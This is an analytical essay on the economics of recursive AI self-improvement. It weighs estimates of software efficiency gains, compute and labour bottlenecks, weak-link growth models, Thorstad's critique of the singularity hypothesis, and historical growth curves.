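AI companies publish far less about their models than the Stockfish project does about its engine. Outside researchers therefore estimate how much less computing power a company needs each year to train a model of a given ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, collects these estimates, which differ widely.

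Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency triples every year in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Estimates of the yearly gain for the whole training process are higher, at 3.5-fold in one from 2025 and tenfold in one that Ho published in 2026. The training needed to match the text prediction of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

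Research input has also grown quickly. The number of staff at leading AI companies rose two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and his co-authors assume that research effort and efficiency both triple each year, which makes r equal to 1. The next table shows how much the result depends on those two figures.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if research effort triples each year | r if research effort doubles each year |
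|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.83 | 1.3 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 3.5-fold (whole process) | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 10-fold (whole process) | 2.1 | 3.3 |

Plausible inputs therefore give anything from a loop that fades quickly to one that accelerates sharply. All of these figures also come from the simple method of dividing growth rates, which for Stockfish gave a result almost three times as high as the better estimate. Cunningham and his co-authors argue that AI efficiency has improved steadily enough to make the simple method a reasonable approximation. That may be right for the past, but the method will no longer be a reasonable approximation if AI changes the pace of research.

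The first two rows come from work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that efficiency improved faster for large models than for small ones. Some methods save far more computing power on large models than on small ones. When a company already using such a method trains a larger model, its measured efficiency rises without any new discovery. A software explosion on a fixed stock of chips would not get this part of the gain.

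The table's measure of research effort also combines people and computing power, whereas automated research would mainly add labour. According to one estimate in the same collection, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has that weight, tripling the number of researchers without adding computing power raises research effort only 1.44-fold.

### Forethought's forecast

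In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson distinguish two effects of automation. Soon after AI systems can do all AI research, companies should be able to run far more of them than there are leading human researchers. Progress would therefore become much faster at once, whatever the value of r, but whether it kept accelerating would depend on r.

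In a second 2025 report for Forethought, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated how large and how fast an explosion could be. Their model has three main unknowns: the initial speed-up, the value of r, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They ran the model many times, drawing each value at random from a wide range. The range for r was 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, which amounts to assuming a probability of about 58% that r is above 1.

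The estimated limit on software improvement is between 6 and 16 factors of ten. Effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the software that uses it, has recently grown about tenfold a year. Software alone could therefore deliver the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of recent progress before reaching that limit.

Davidson and Houlden gave about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Three years of progress at the recent rate is a thousandfold gain. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites Davidson for a leap of that size and contrasts it with interviews in which AI researchers expected the pace to rise two- to twentyfold.

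Much of this forecast depends on the initial speed-up. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, and software efficiency that triples each year doubles about every 7.6 months. To fit ten doublings into a year, research would have to start about 4 times as fast as now if r is 1.2, and about 16 times as fast if r is 0.8. Even if r is below 1, a large enough initial jump could produce a thousandfold gain within a year, though progress would slow throughout.

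The 60% figure also applies only if AI has already automated all the research. In August 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, asked forecasters who did not assume full automation whether effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert put the probability at 20%, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an unusually good record) put it at 8%.

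### How strong the loop is now

AI already does part of the work of AI research, so Cunningham and his co-authors ask whether the present, partial loop could sustain acceleration by itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Their condition, in slightly simplified form, is

r × (proportional gain in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1

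The 6.5 comes from the relationship between computing power and scores on the index, and it means that doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. The left side of the condition is the strength of the loop, or how much further improvement each improvement produces. When r is 1, the loop sustains itself if each extra index point makes research at least 15% more productive.

To see how close companies are, Cunningham and his co-authors compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. In 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold productivity gain from a recent model. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well below 15%.

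Cunningham and his co-authors think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of discoveries. Faster engineering raises total research effort by less than the reported gain, because research needs computing power as well as labour.

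The next table applies their condition to a wider range of figures, with research effort tripling each year as before. A value above 1 means the loop sustains itself.

| Gain in research effort over 16 points | Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2-fold | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 0.47 | 0.56 | 1.18 |

In all but one case, the loop is too weak to sustain acceleration on its own. The exception combines the highest productivity claim with the highest estimate of efficiency growth, so someone who believes both would conclude that self-sustaining acceleration has already begun.

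The capabilities index gives a reason to doubt the tenfold figure. Tenfold efficiency growth should add about 15 points a year, and the historical four- to fivefold annual growth in computing power for training should add another 9 or 10, for a total of about 25. The best score has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year, much closer to the 16 to 18 points implied by threefold efficiency growth and the same growth in computing power. This check isn't conclusive, because outsiders know little about how much computing power companies have used for training since 2024.

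The technology writer Ramez Naam reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He estimated that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2, near the top of the table. He added that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

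The strength is probably rising. AI models that could barely write a sentence did nothing for AI research, but recent models help a great deal. In tests of research decisions, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The gain from the latest few index points could be much larger than the average over all 16.

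The calibration is also very rough. In a note (METR 2026), two of the co-authors call it a first draft and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful, and estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't exclude one, since r was high for chips even though ideas were getting harder to find there too.

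### Is progress accelerating?

Public measures show that AI progress sped up in 2024, but not that it has kept accelerating. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The pace has been steady since then, at 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026 according to a later Epoch AI page. If each point represents the same percentage gain in capability, as Cunningham and his co-authors assume, a steady rise in the index means exponential growth in capability. A single increase in the growth rate followed by a constant rate looks more like one of Hanson's growth modes than a hyperbola.

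METR's time horizon shows a similar pattern. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The average doubling time was 5.7 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2.9 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 and 3.4 months from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6.

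A hyperbola fitted to the first two of these doubling times would give a third of about two months. These four models therefore fit a single increase in speed better than a continuing acceleration. But the evidence is limited. METR changed its method in March 2026, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the horizon can't be used to determine what happened later in 2026.

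Even if time horizons rose hyperbolically, capability might not. An AI system that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon while being no more capable than a person. The index's scale is partly a convention, so stretching its upper end could make the same scores look like accelerating growth.

Evidence from inside the companies suggests a larger change. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Anthropic reported that its systems completed 26% of its AI research and development in August with only general direction from people, compared with 1% in March. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. If AI took over 26% of a fixed amount of work, people could concentrate on the other 74% and finish 1.35 times as fast. The actual effect could be larger, since AI also does work that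 nobody would otherwise have done.

In September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. By early November, according to Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, it acknowledged that the pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. METR also studied Anthropic's progress from the inside. In a report quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, METR concluded that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration of late 2025. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

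This is the strongest evidence so far that the loop has begun to affect the pace of AI progress, although it comes from private data and Anthropic's own index. Several forecasters shortened their timelines in response, including Paul Christiano and the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI scenarios and forecasts. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks these updates went in the right direction, but that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility. He also asks why anyone's forecast should depend so heavily on the exact points in one graph.

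### A faster pace is not yet a hyperbola

A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of progress. If the loop's strength is 0.5, each improvement leads to another half as large, and so on, for a total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 2 times the original improvement. If adding staff and computing power would triple efficiency every year without the loop, efficiency would eventually grow ninefold a year with it. Growth would be twice as fast but still exponential, and it would die away if companies stopped adding staff and computing power.

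The same reasoning gives a rough estimate from the evidence on Anthropic. If its pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have risen by only a fifth. A loop with a strength of 0.4 would explain the difference. That is well above Naam's estimate but less than half the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration. The estimate assumes that the effects of AI have had time to build up. If they haven't, the current strength could be higher.

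Some increases in pace are temporary. Suppose that research effort and efficiency both triple each year, with λ and r equal to 1, and that a new AI tool doubles research effort but never improves again. The growth rate of efficiency doubles at first, but it is 20% above its old level after one year and 6% above it after two, because the extra research has used up the easier discoveries.

AI might also speed up only some kinds of improvement, producing what Cunningham and his co-authors call a growth spurt. If training consists of two steps that cost the same, and AI improves only one of them, the first doubling of that step's efficiency raises overall efficiency by 33%. The next two doublings raise it by 20% and 11%. However efficient that step becomes, overall efficiency can at most double. Early in such a spurt, progress could look as if it were taking off.

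A self-sustaining loop can also go unnoticed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the feedback from each improvement with the increasing difficulty of research, much as epidemiologists ask whether each infection leads to more than one other. The feedback can pass the critical level, where the loop sustains itself, before anyone notices an acceleration, just as an epidemic can start with a handful of cases. Progress can also be rapid below that level if companies keep adding resources.

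They have also been adding resources very quickly. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Some of the resulting gain comes from using far more computing power, and only the part that comes from better models belongs to the software loop. METR's report covers the growth of training compute, but staff, experiments and the number of AI agents at work also affect the pace of progress.

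To measure the loop itself, a company would have to hold those inputs fixed. It could give similar teams the same staff, computing power and budget for running AI, randomly assign each team a model from one of several successive generations, and compare how much each team improved the next model. If r is 1, the loop would be self-sustaining once teams with a model one index point better did at least 15% more research. Cunningham and his co-authors call for a randomised trial of what extra capability adds to productivity, but no AI company has published one.

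## What could hold the loop back

Falling birth rates broke the old loop between people and ideas, and something else could weaken a new loop that runs on machines. Some limits could stop growth from accelerating at all, while slow construction might only delay the acceleration. A physical ceiling might end it, but perhaps only after output had risen a hundredfold. In Roodman's simulation of an economy that exhausts its resources, for example, the collapse comes after a period of explosive growth.

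### AI researchers without enough computing power

In a software explosion, a growing number of AI researchers have to share a fixed stock of chips for their experiments, so the outcome depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists often describe this with the formula that Hanson used to combine growth modes. Write L for research labour, K for the computing power used in experiments, w for the weight of computing power and E for the elasticity of substitution:

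research effort = (w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/E

If E is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows and computing power sets a ceiling on research effort. Suppose the two inputs have equal weights and K stays at 1. With E = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the ceiling is (1/2)^(−1), or 2, so unlimited AI labour would only double research effort. With E = 0.83, ρ is −0.2 and the ceiling is (1/2)^(−5), or 32.

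| Elasticity | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.8 | × 2.0 | × 2 |
| 0.71 | × 2.4 | × 4.9 | × 5.7 |
| 0.83 | × 2.8 | × 10 | × 32 |
| 1 | × 3.2 | × 32 | No ceiling |

Even without a ceiling, fixed computing power makes acceleration harder. With E = 1 and equal weights, doubling labour raises research effort by only 41%. Progress would then accelerate only if r, the returns to labour and computing power together, were above 2 instead of 1. If labour's weight is one third, r has to be above 3. With E = 0.83 and equal weights, the threshold rises as labour grows, reaching about 5 when labour has increased 1,000-fold. Few estimates of r for software are that high.

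Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate E from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When chips get cheaper relative to wages, a company has a reason to use more computing power per employee. If it uses a lot more, computing power and labor are probably easy to substitute for each other.

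The first version gives E = 2.58 (standard error 0.34). At that value there is no ceiling, and the long-run condition for an explosion is again r above 1. The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, so each experiment becomes more expensive as models grow. It gives E = −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

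Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second version, because it makes the number of large experiments constant and puts the same training figures on both sides of the regression. The first version is also sensitive to how they calculate chip prices. One alternative gives E = 0.89, which they describe as qualitatively similar although it falls on the other side of 1. At that value there would be a ceiling, but a very high one, roughly 300 times the starting level with equal weights.

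Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives several reasons to expect compute to be only a weak bottleneck. Estimates from the wider economy mostly put E, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, between 0.45 and 0.87, but they come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. A software explosion would change that ratio by many factors of ten. The estimates also reflect the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. Eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if all their colleagues were as good as the best one.

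The most important reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If an improvement doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments they can run, research effort doubles whatever the value of E, and the threshold is again r = 1. A sceptic can answer that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Forethought points out that software progress did not slow even though training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for a decade, which reduced the number of such large experiments the world could run. That is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but it doesn't rule out a milder bottleneck, because the number of researchers rose quickly over the same period.

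Forethought also considers a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible, which is partly why it prefers an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. But the elasticity determines the ceiling, so this argument adds little for anyone who doesn't already share Forethought's intuition about the ceiling. Forethought is cautious in its own conclusion, giving a 10–40% chance that software alone could deliver a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute within a year.

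*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that running AI researchers and training each new model require computing power, as experiments do. A shortage of computing power for either purpose could weaken the loop. Training data could also run short, although Forethought replies that better software includes methods that learn as much from less data.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that the evidence on computing power is mixed. An explosion in software alone looks impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, but nobody knows whether they do. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* suggests giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets. This would be much more informative than 27 observations of what companies chose to buy.

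### Work that stays slow

Playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes as it did in Beethoven's day. Musicians' wages must keep up with wages elsewhere, or fewer people would become musicians, so concerts get more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. If people can't easily substitute the cheap goods for the expensive services, sectors with slow productivity growth take a growing share of spending and slow overall growth.

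Suppose half of all spending goes on goods whose output grows by 20% a year, and half on services whose output never grows. At first the economy grows by 10% a year. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, after 20 years there are 38 times as many goods, but they account for only 2.5% of spending. Growth has fallen to about 0.5% a year, and total output can never exceed twice its starting level.

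Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same reasoning to tasks, and call the scarce ones weak links. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(E/(1−E))

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so with an elasticity of substitution (E) of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only 2%. If cognitive work is worth a third of the economy, infinite productivity in all of it would raise output by about 19% at the preferred E of 0.3.

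The calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses almost the same model but lets workers and other inputs move to the remaining tasks. The exponent then becomes 1/(1−E), which makes a large difference.

| Elasticity | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they all move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | × 1.19 | × 1.78 |
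| 0.5 | × 1.5 | × 2.25 |
| 0.75 | × 3.4 | × 5.1 |

The truth is probably somewhere between the two columns, since it takes time for an accountant to become an electrician. Even the right-hand column shows a one-off gain, not a permanently higher growth rate.

Past experience supports the weak-link argument. Jones notes that a present-day desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing by about 2% a year (reported in Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). But those computers couldn't replace a worker across most tasks, so this is weaker evidence about AI that can do nearly everything.

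Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. They assume that people get only 0.5% better at their tasks each year, a figure they chose by introspection, and they take the speed of machine progress from history. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If they improve everywhere as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If such tasks remain, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year.

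These results depend on how many tasks machines took over in the past, which Jones and Tonetti estimated by asking ChatGPT. They call this a "heroic measurement". In the main business estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they did. If the true rate of automation was half the ChatGPT estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes weak links. Growth forecasts also depend on how soon automation arrives. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor puts growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040, somewhat above the figure in their March draft, but predicts at least 30%, expecting automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

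Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. The same equation implies that automating the last tasks raises output the most. Suppose machines take over one percentage point of all tasks every year, E is 0.5, and people move freely to the tasks that are left. The first year raises output by 2%. The year in which the human share falls from 10% to 9% raises it by 23%, and the year in which it falls from 5% to 4% raises it by 56%. Weak links can therefore make growth look ordinary for decades and then very fast, provided that machines take over the last few tasks too.

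Research has weak links too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes improvements that let a chip do more of the research AI can already do from improvements that reduce the share of research only people can do. When research tasks are hard to substitute for one another, eventually only the second kind helps. With an elasticity of substitution (E) of 0.5 and AI labour already abundant, each 1% fall in the human-only share raises research effort by about 2%.

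### Looking for a singularity in economic statistics

If machines were escaping these limits, ordinary economic statistics should eventually show it. William Nordhaus looked for signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). In his model, growth explodes if the elasticity of substitution between information technology and other inputs is above 1. A growing share of spending would then go to computing as it became cheaper. Productivity growth would speed up, capital per unit of output would rise, and the owners of capital would receive a growing share of income.

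Most of his tests were negative. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock had both risen, but so slowly that a singularity looked about a century or more away.

Jones and Tonetti's figures allow a rough update of Nordhaus's test based on capital's share of income. In American private business, that share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. At that pace, it would take almost 150 years to reach 100%. So the share is still rising, as a singularity requires, but no faster than Nordhaus's conclusion suggested.

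A negative result from these tests today is only weak evidence about later decades. In Jones and Tonetti's business-as-usual simulation, the economy that eventually explodes and the one that eventually stagnates are indistinguishable for about 75 years. The tests also could not detect a software loop inside a few AI companies before it affected the rest of the economy.

### Construction, delay and regulation

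Erdil and Besiroglu weigh nine objections to explosive growth and think most are unlikely to prevent it on their own. They still put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

Erdil and Besiroglu ask how quickly an economy could build AI workers if technology didn't improve. If an AI system that does one person's work costs $15,000, output can grow by more than 30% a year once people save about 20% of it, an ordinary savings rate. The $15,000 figure is based on an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. A less favourable estimate is ten times as high, and at the resulting cost people would have to save everything they produced to reach the same growth. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots and any rise in chip prices as demand grows. Cheaper chips would help, and Erdil and Besiroglu expected chip prices to halve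 about every two and a half years.

Building takes time as well as money. China's economy has grown by around 10% a year for long periods and 15% in its best years, so explosive growth would require building about twice as fast as in the fastest construction boom on record. Erdil and Besiroglu find that, in their model, delays of a few years between investing and using the new equipment lower growth only slightly, so they postpone an acceleration without preventing it.

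Slow automation could prevent explosive growth by spreading the gains over more years. If full automation would eventually multiply output by 10,000, automating over 80 years would give average growth of only 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu consider 80 years implausible and 30 to 40 years about the slowest likely case. At 35 years, average growth is almost exactly 30% a year. Their slowest likely case is therefore close to the threshold for explosive growth, although growth would be uneven and probably fastest towards the end.

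Unreliable AI could have a similar effect. If companies can't trust AI systems to act as intended, they will keep people in charge of important decisions. Erdil and Besiroglu think this could block explosive growth if people kept 25% of tasks and E were about one third. Fully automating the rest would then multiply output by 8, which is only eight years of growth at 30% a year. They consider both values pessimistic, but even a small human share can limit growth when tasks are hard to substitute for one another.

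Regulation can keep people doing tasks that AI could otherwise take over. Governments could restrict large training runs, require human supervision in hospitals and courts, or limit the data companies can use. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would hold worldwide for decades, because AI would offer enormous economic and military advantages. They compare the problem to nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons but not stopped it.

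Their other example is England's ban on machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers and emigrants evaded it, and Parliament had repealed it by the 1840s. But England was trying to stop other countries from using machines that it welcomed at home. A government that wants less automation within its own borders has an easier task. Large data centres are also easier to find than blueprints, at least until better software lets people train powerful systems on much less hardware.

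Erdil and Besiroglu also use the historical record to estimate how often new obstacles appear. After farming began, the growth rate rose about thirtyfold before meeting one serious obstacle, the fall in fertility. From this they infer a 40% chance of another obstacle before growth rises another tenfold. This estimate is very rough because it relies on a single past obstacle, and their final figure is much lower. Given the low returns to research in the US economy, fixed inputs would need a weight above about 0.32 in production to stop the economic loop, and they think the true weight is smaller.

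### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad makes the fullest philosophical argument that an intelligence explosion is unlikely. He addresses a strong version of the idea, in which AI systems improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim like this needs exceptionally strong evidence, and he cites the 1960 population forecast as a warning against extrapolating hyperbolic growth.

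He also argues that good ideas become harder to find and that one slow component can hold up a whole process. For example, if nine tenths of an algorithm's running time becomes instantaneous, the algorithm runs only ten times as fast. He adds that physical limits eventually stop rapid growth. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.

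His main example of ideas getting harder to find is the computer chip, but r for transistor density is about 5 despite the fall in research productivity, so the example supports him less than it seems to. Diminishing returns rule out an explosion only if they are steep enough, so his argument needs an estimate of r.

Thorstad's last argument is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. If intelligence had grown in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

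But the comparison depends heavily on the units. On the Elo scale used in chess, each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Thorstad wrote that nobody had offered a plausible measure of performance that rises exponentially. METR's time horizon now rises exponentially, though it measures the length of tasks AI can complete, not intelligence. Thorstad is still right that faster chips don't automatically mean proportionally better researchers, and the software loop depends on research output.

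Thorstad then examines the arguments that returns will stay high. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that more intelligent systems are always at least proportionally better at designing their successors, and cited how much more Alan Turing achieved than an average person. Thorstad answers that one case from the early days of computing can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably as intelligent as he was but didn't design computers. Bostrom had argued that roughly constant effort doubled computing capacity every 18 months, but Thorstad points out that the effort had risen enormously.

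Some of the best replies to the paper appeared under Riley Harris's summary of it on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter cited Erdil and Besiroglu to argue that standard growth models predict hyperbolic growth even when ideas get harder to find, if AI can replace workers and output can pay for more AI. A defender of the paper answered that it presents diminishing returns as a reason for doubt, not as a proof, and that it concerns machine intelligence rather than the economy. The defender also distinguished accelerating growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising, from accelerated growth, in which it rises once.

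Another commenter questioned whether bottlenecks are independent, since when data is scarce, researchers can look for methods that need less of it or use computing power to generate more. This is a reasonable objection to treating any single shortage as decisive, but it assumes that the inputs are good substitutes, which Whitfill and Wu could not establish.

Thorstad's argument is strongest against sudden, sustained explosions that take AI far beyond human ability within months, and weaker against more moderate versions. One commenter suggested that economic growth of more than tenfold in a decade, or about 26% a year, should count as a singularity. That could happen without infinite growth or machines that exceed people by as much as people exceed mice.

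### How much growth fits under the ceilings

Nobody disputes that physical limits exist. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, treats how far away those limits are as a separate question from whether progress accelerates before reaching them. Erdil and Besiroglu roughly estimate that distance for energy and land. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about 1,100 times as much energy as people use. Towns, roads and other built-up areas cover 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. The table shows how long growth could continue if output needed energy and built-up land in the same proportions as now.

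| Limit | Possible increase in output | Time at 30% a year | Time at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitable land | × 67 | 16 years | 142 years |
| Sunlight | × 1,100 | 27 years | 237 years |

People couldn't use all of Earth's land or sunlight, since crops and ecosystems need them too. Nuclear power could add to the energy supply, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and supplying several hundred times today's energy consumption with nuclear plants would warm the planet considerably. But output has long grown faster than energy use in many rich countries, and better technology could make each square kilometre and each unit of energy more productive.

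On a hyperbolic curve with Roodman's B of 0.55, a 67-fold rise in output multiplies the growth rate by about ten. Growth that started at 3% a year would reach 30% just as the economy ran out of habitable land. If output per square kilometre also rose tenfold, growth could reach about 100% a year before land ran out. Land could therefore end an economic explosion soon after it began, but only if technology did little to reduce the land that output requires.

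Forethought estimates that software has more room to improve, between 6 and 16 factors of ten. If r is 1.2 and nothing else holds research back, software's growth rate rises tenfold after 6 factors of ten of improvement and almost 500-fold after 16.

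## What the historical record adds to the case about AI

The estimates of r, the evidence on bottlenecks and the physical limits all come from modern data, so someone could argue about AI and growth without mentioning anything before 1950. But many people who take explosive growth seriously also appeal to the past ten thousand years. Some extend the curve, expecting growth to accelerate again because it accelerated for most of history. Others rely on the mechanism behind the curve and argue that AI would restore the link between output and researchers that falling birth rates broke. A more modest argument is that growth rates have changed enormously before, so we shouldn't treat 2 or 3% a year as a law. Each argument needs different evidence, and a reader can reject one and keep the others.

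### Extending the curve

The 1960 population forecast extended a hyperbola and failed, and the same method fails for world output. In Roodman's data, as Davidson reads them, growth first exceeded 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500, a thirteenth as long. If the third had again taken a thirteenth as long as the one before, growth would have reached 30% in the 1940s, but it is still about 3%.

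A defender of the curve can start from today's growth rate instead of the rate the curve implies, as Davidson does in one model. He divides history into periods in which output grew by a factor of 1.6 and records how much the growth rate changed from each period to the next. He then projects growth by repeatedly multiplying today's rate by past changes picked at random, with recent ones more likely. On average, the growth rate has risen by about 40% each time output doubled, which corresponds to a B of about 0.49. If growth starts at 3.5% and rises by 40% after every doubling, it passes 30% after about 65 years.

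Davidson's preferred version gives a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036, a 50% chance by 2093, and a 15% chance that it never comes. Roodman's fit gives a 50% chance by 2043. The dates depend on how much weight old data get. In Davidson's preferred version, an observation from 1940 counts 73% as much as one from 2000. If it counted only 22% as much, the median date would be 190 years later than with no discount, or 34 years later if he had divided history into doublings. Davidson considers such a steep discount unreasonable, but no statistical test can settle how much weight ancient data should get in a forecast for 2100.

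Neither model includes the fall in fertility. Davidson notes that his adjustment doesn't correct for it, so even the 2093 date depends on the conditions behind the past acceleration still holding.

The curve is even less useful for AI software. Roodman's preferred series has one observation per decade since 1950, while software efficiency may triple in a year. The historical exponents don't apply to software either. For software on fixed chips, B is 1 − 1/r, so a B of 0.55 would require an r of 2.2, and Kremer's B of about 1 would require an extremely large r. Most estimates of r for software are well below 2.2.

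The curve can look better than it is when its dates happen to agree with another forecast. When Davidson wrote, his colleague Ajeya Cotra gave roughly even odds that by 2050 AI would be driving world growth of 20–30% a year. That is close to Roodman's median of 2047 for infinite output. But Cotra estimated when developers could afford enough computing power, and Roodman's equation doesn't include computing power. A defender of the curve could reply that something new has always come along to keep growth accelerating, and that this time it is AI. But growth stopped accelerating more than half a century ago, which makes this reply less convincing.

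Roodman doesn't treat 2047 as a forecast. He thinks that a model that reaches infinity has left the range in which it is accurate. His equations omit, among other things, the time that inventions take to spread. He illustrates the effect of this delay with an economy that grows one generation at a time. It starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and adds each generation's output to every input. The inputs rise to 2, 6 and then 42 units, and output rises to 4, 36 and then 1,764, growing explosively but staying finite in every generation.

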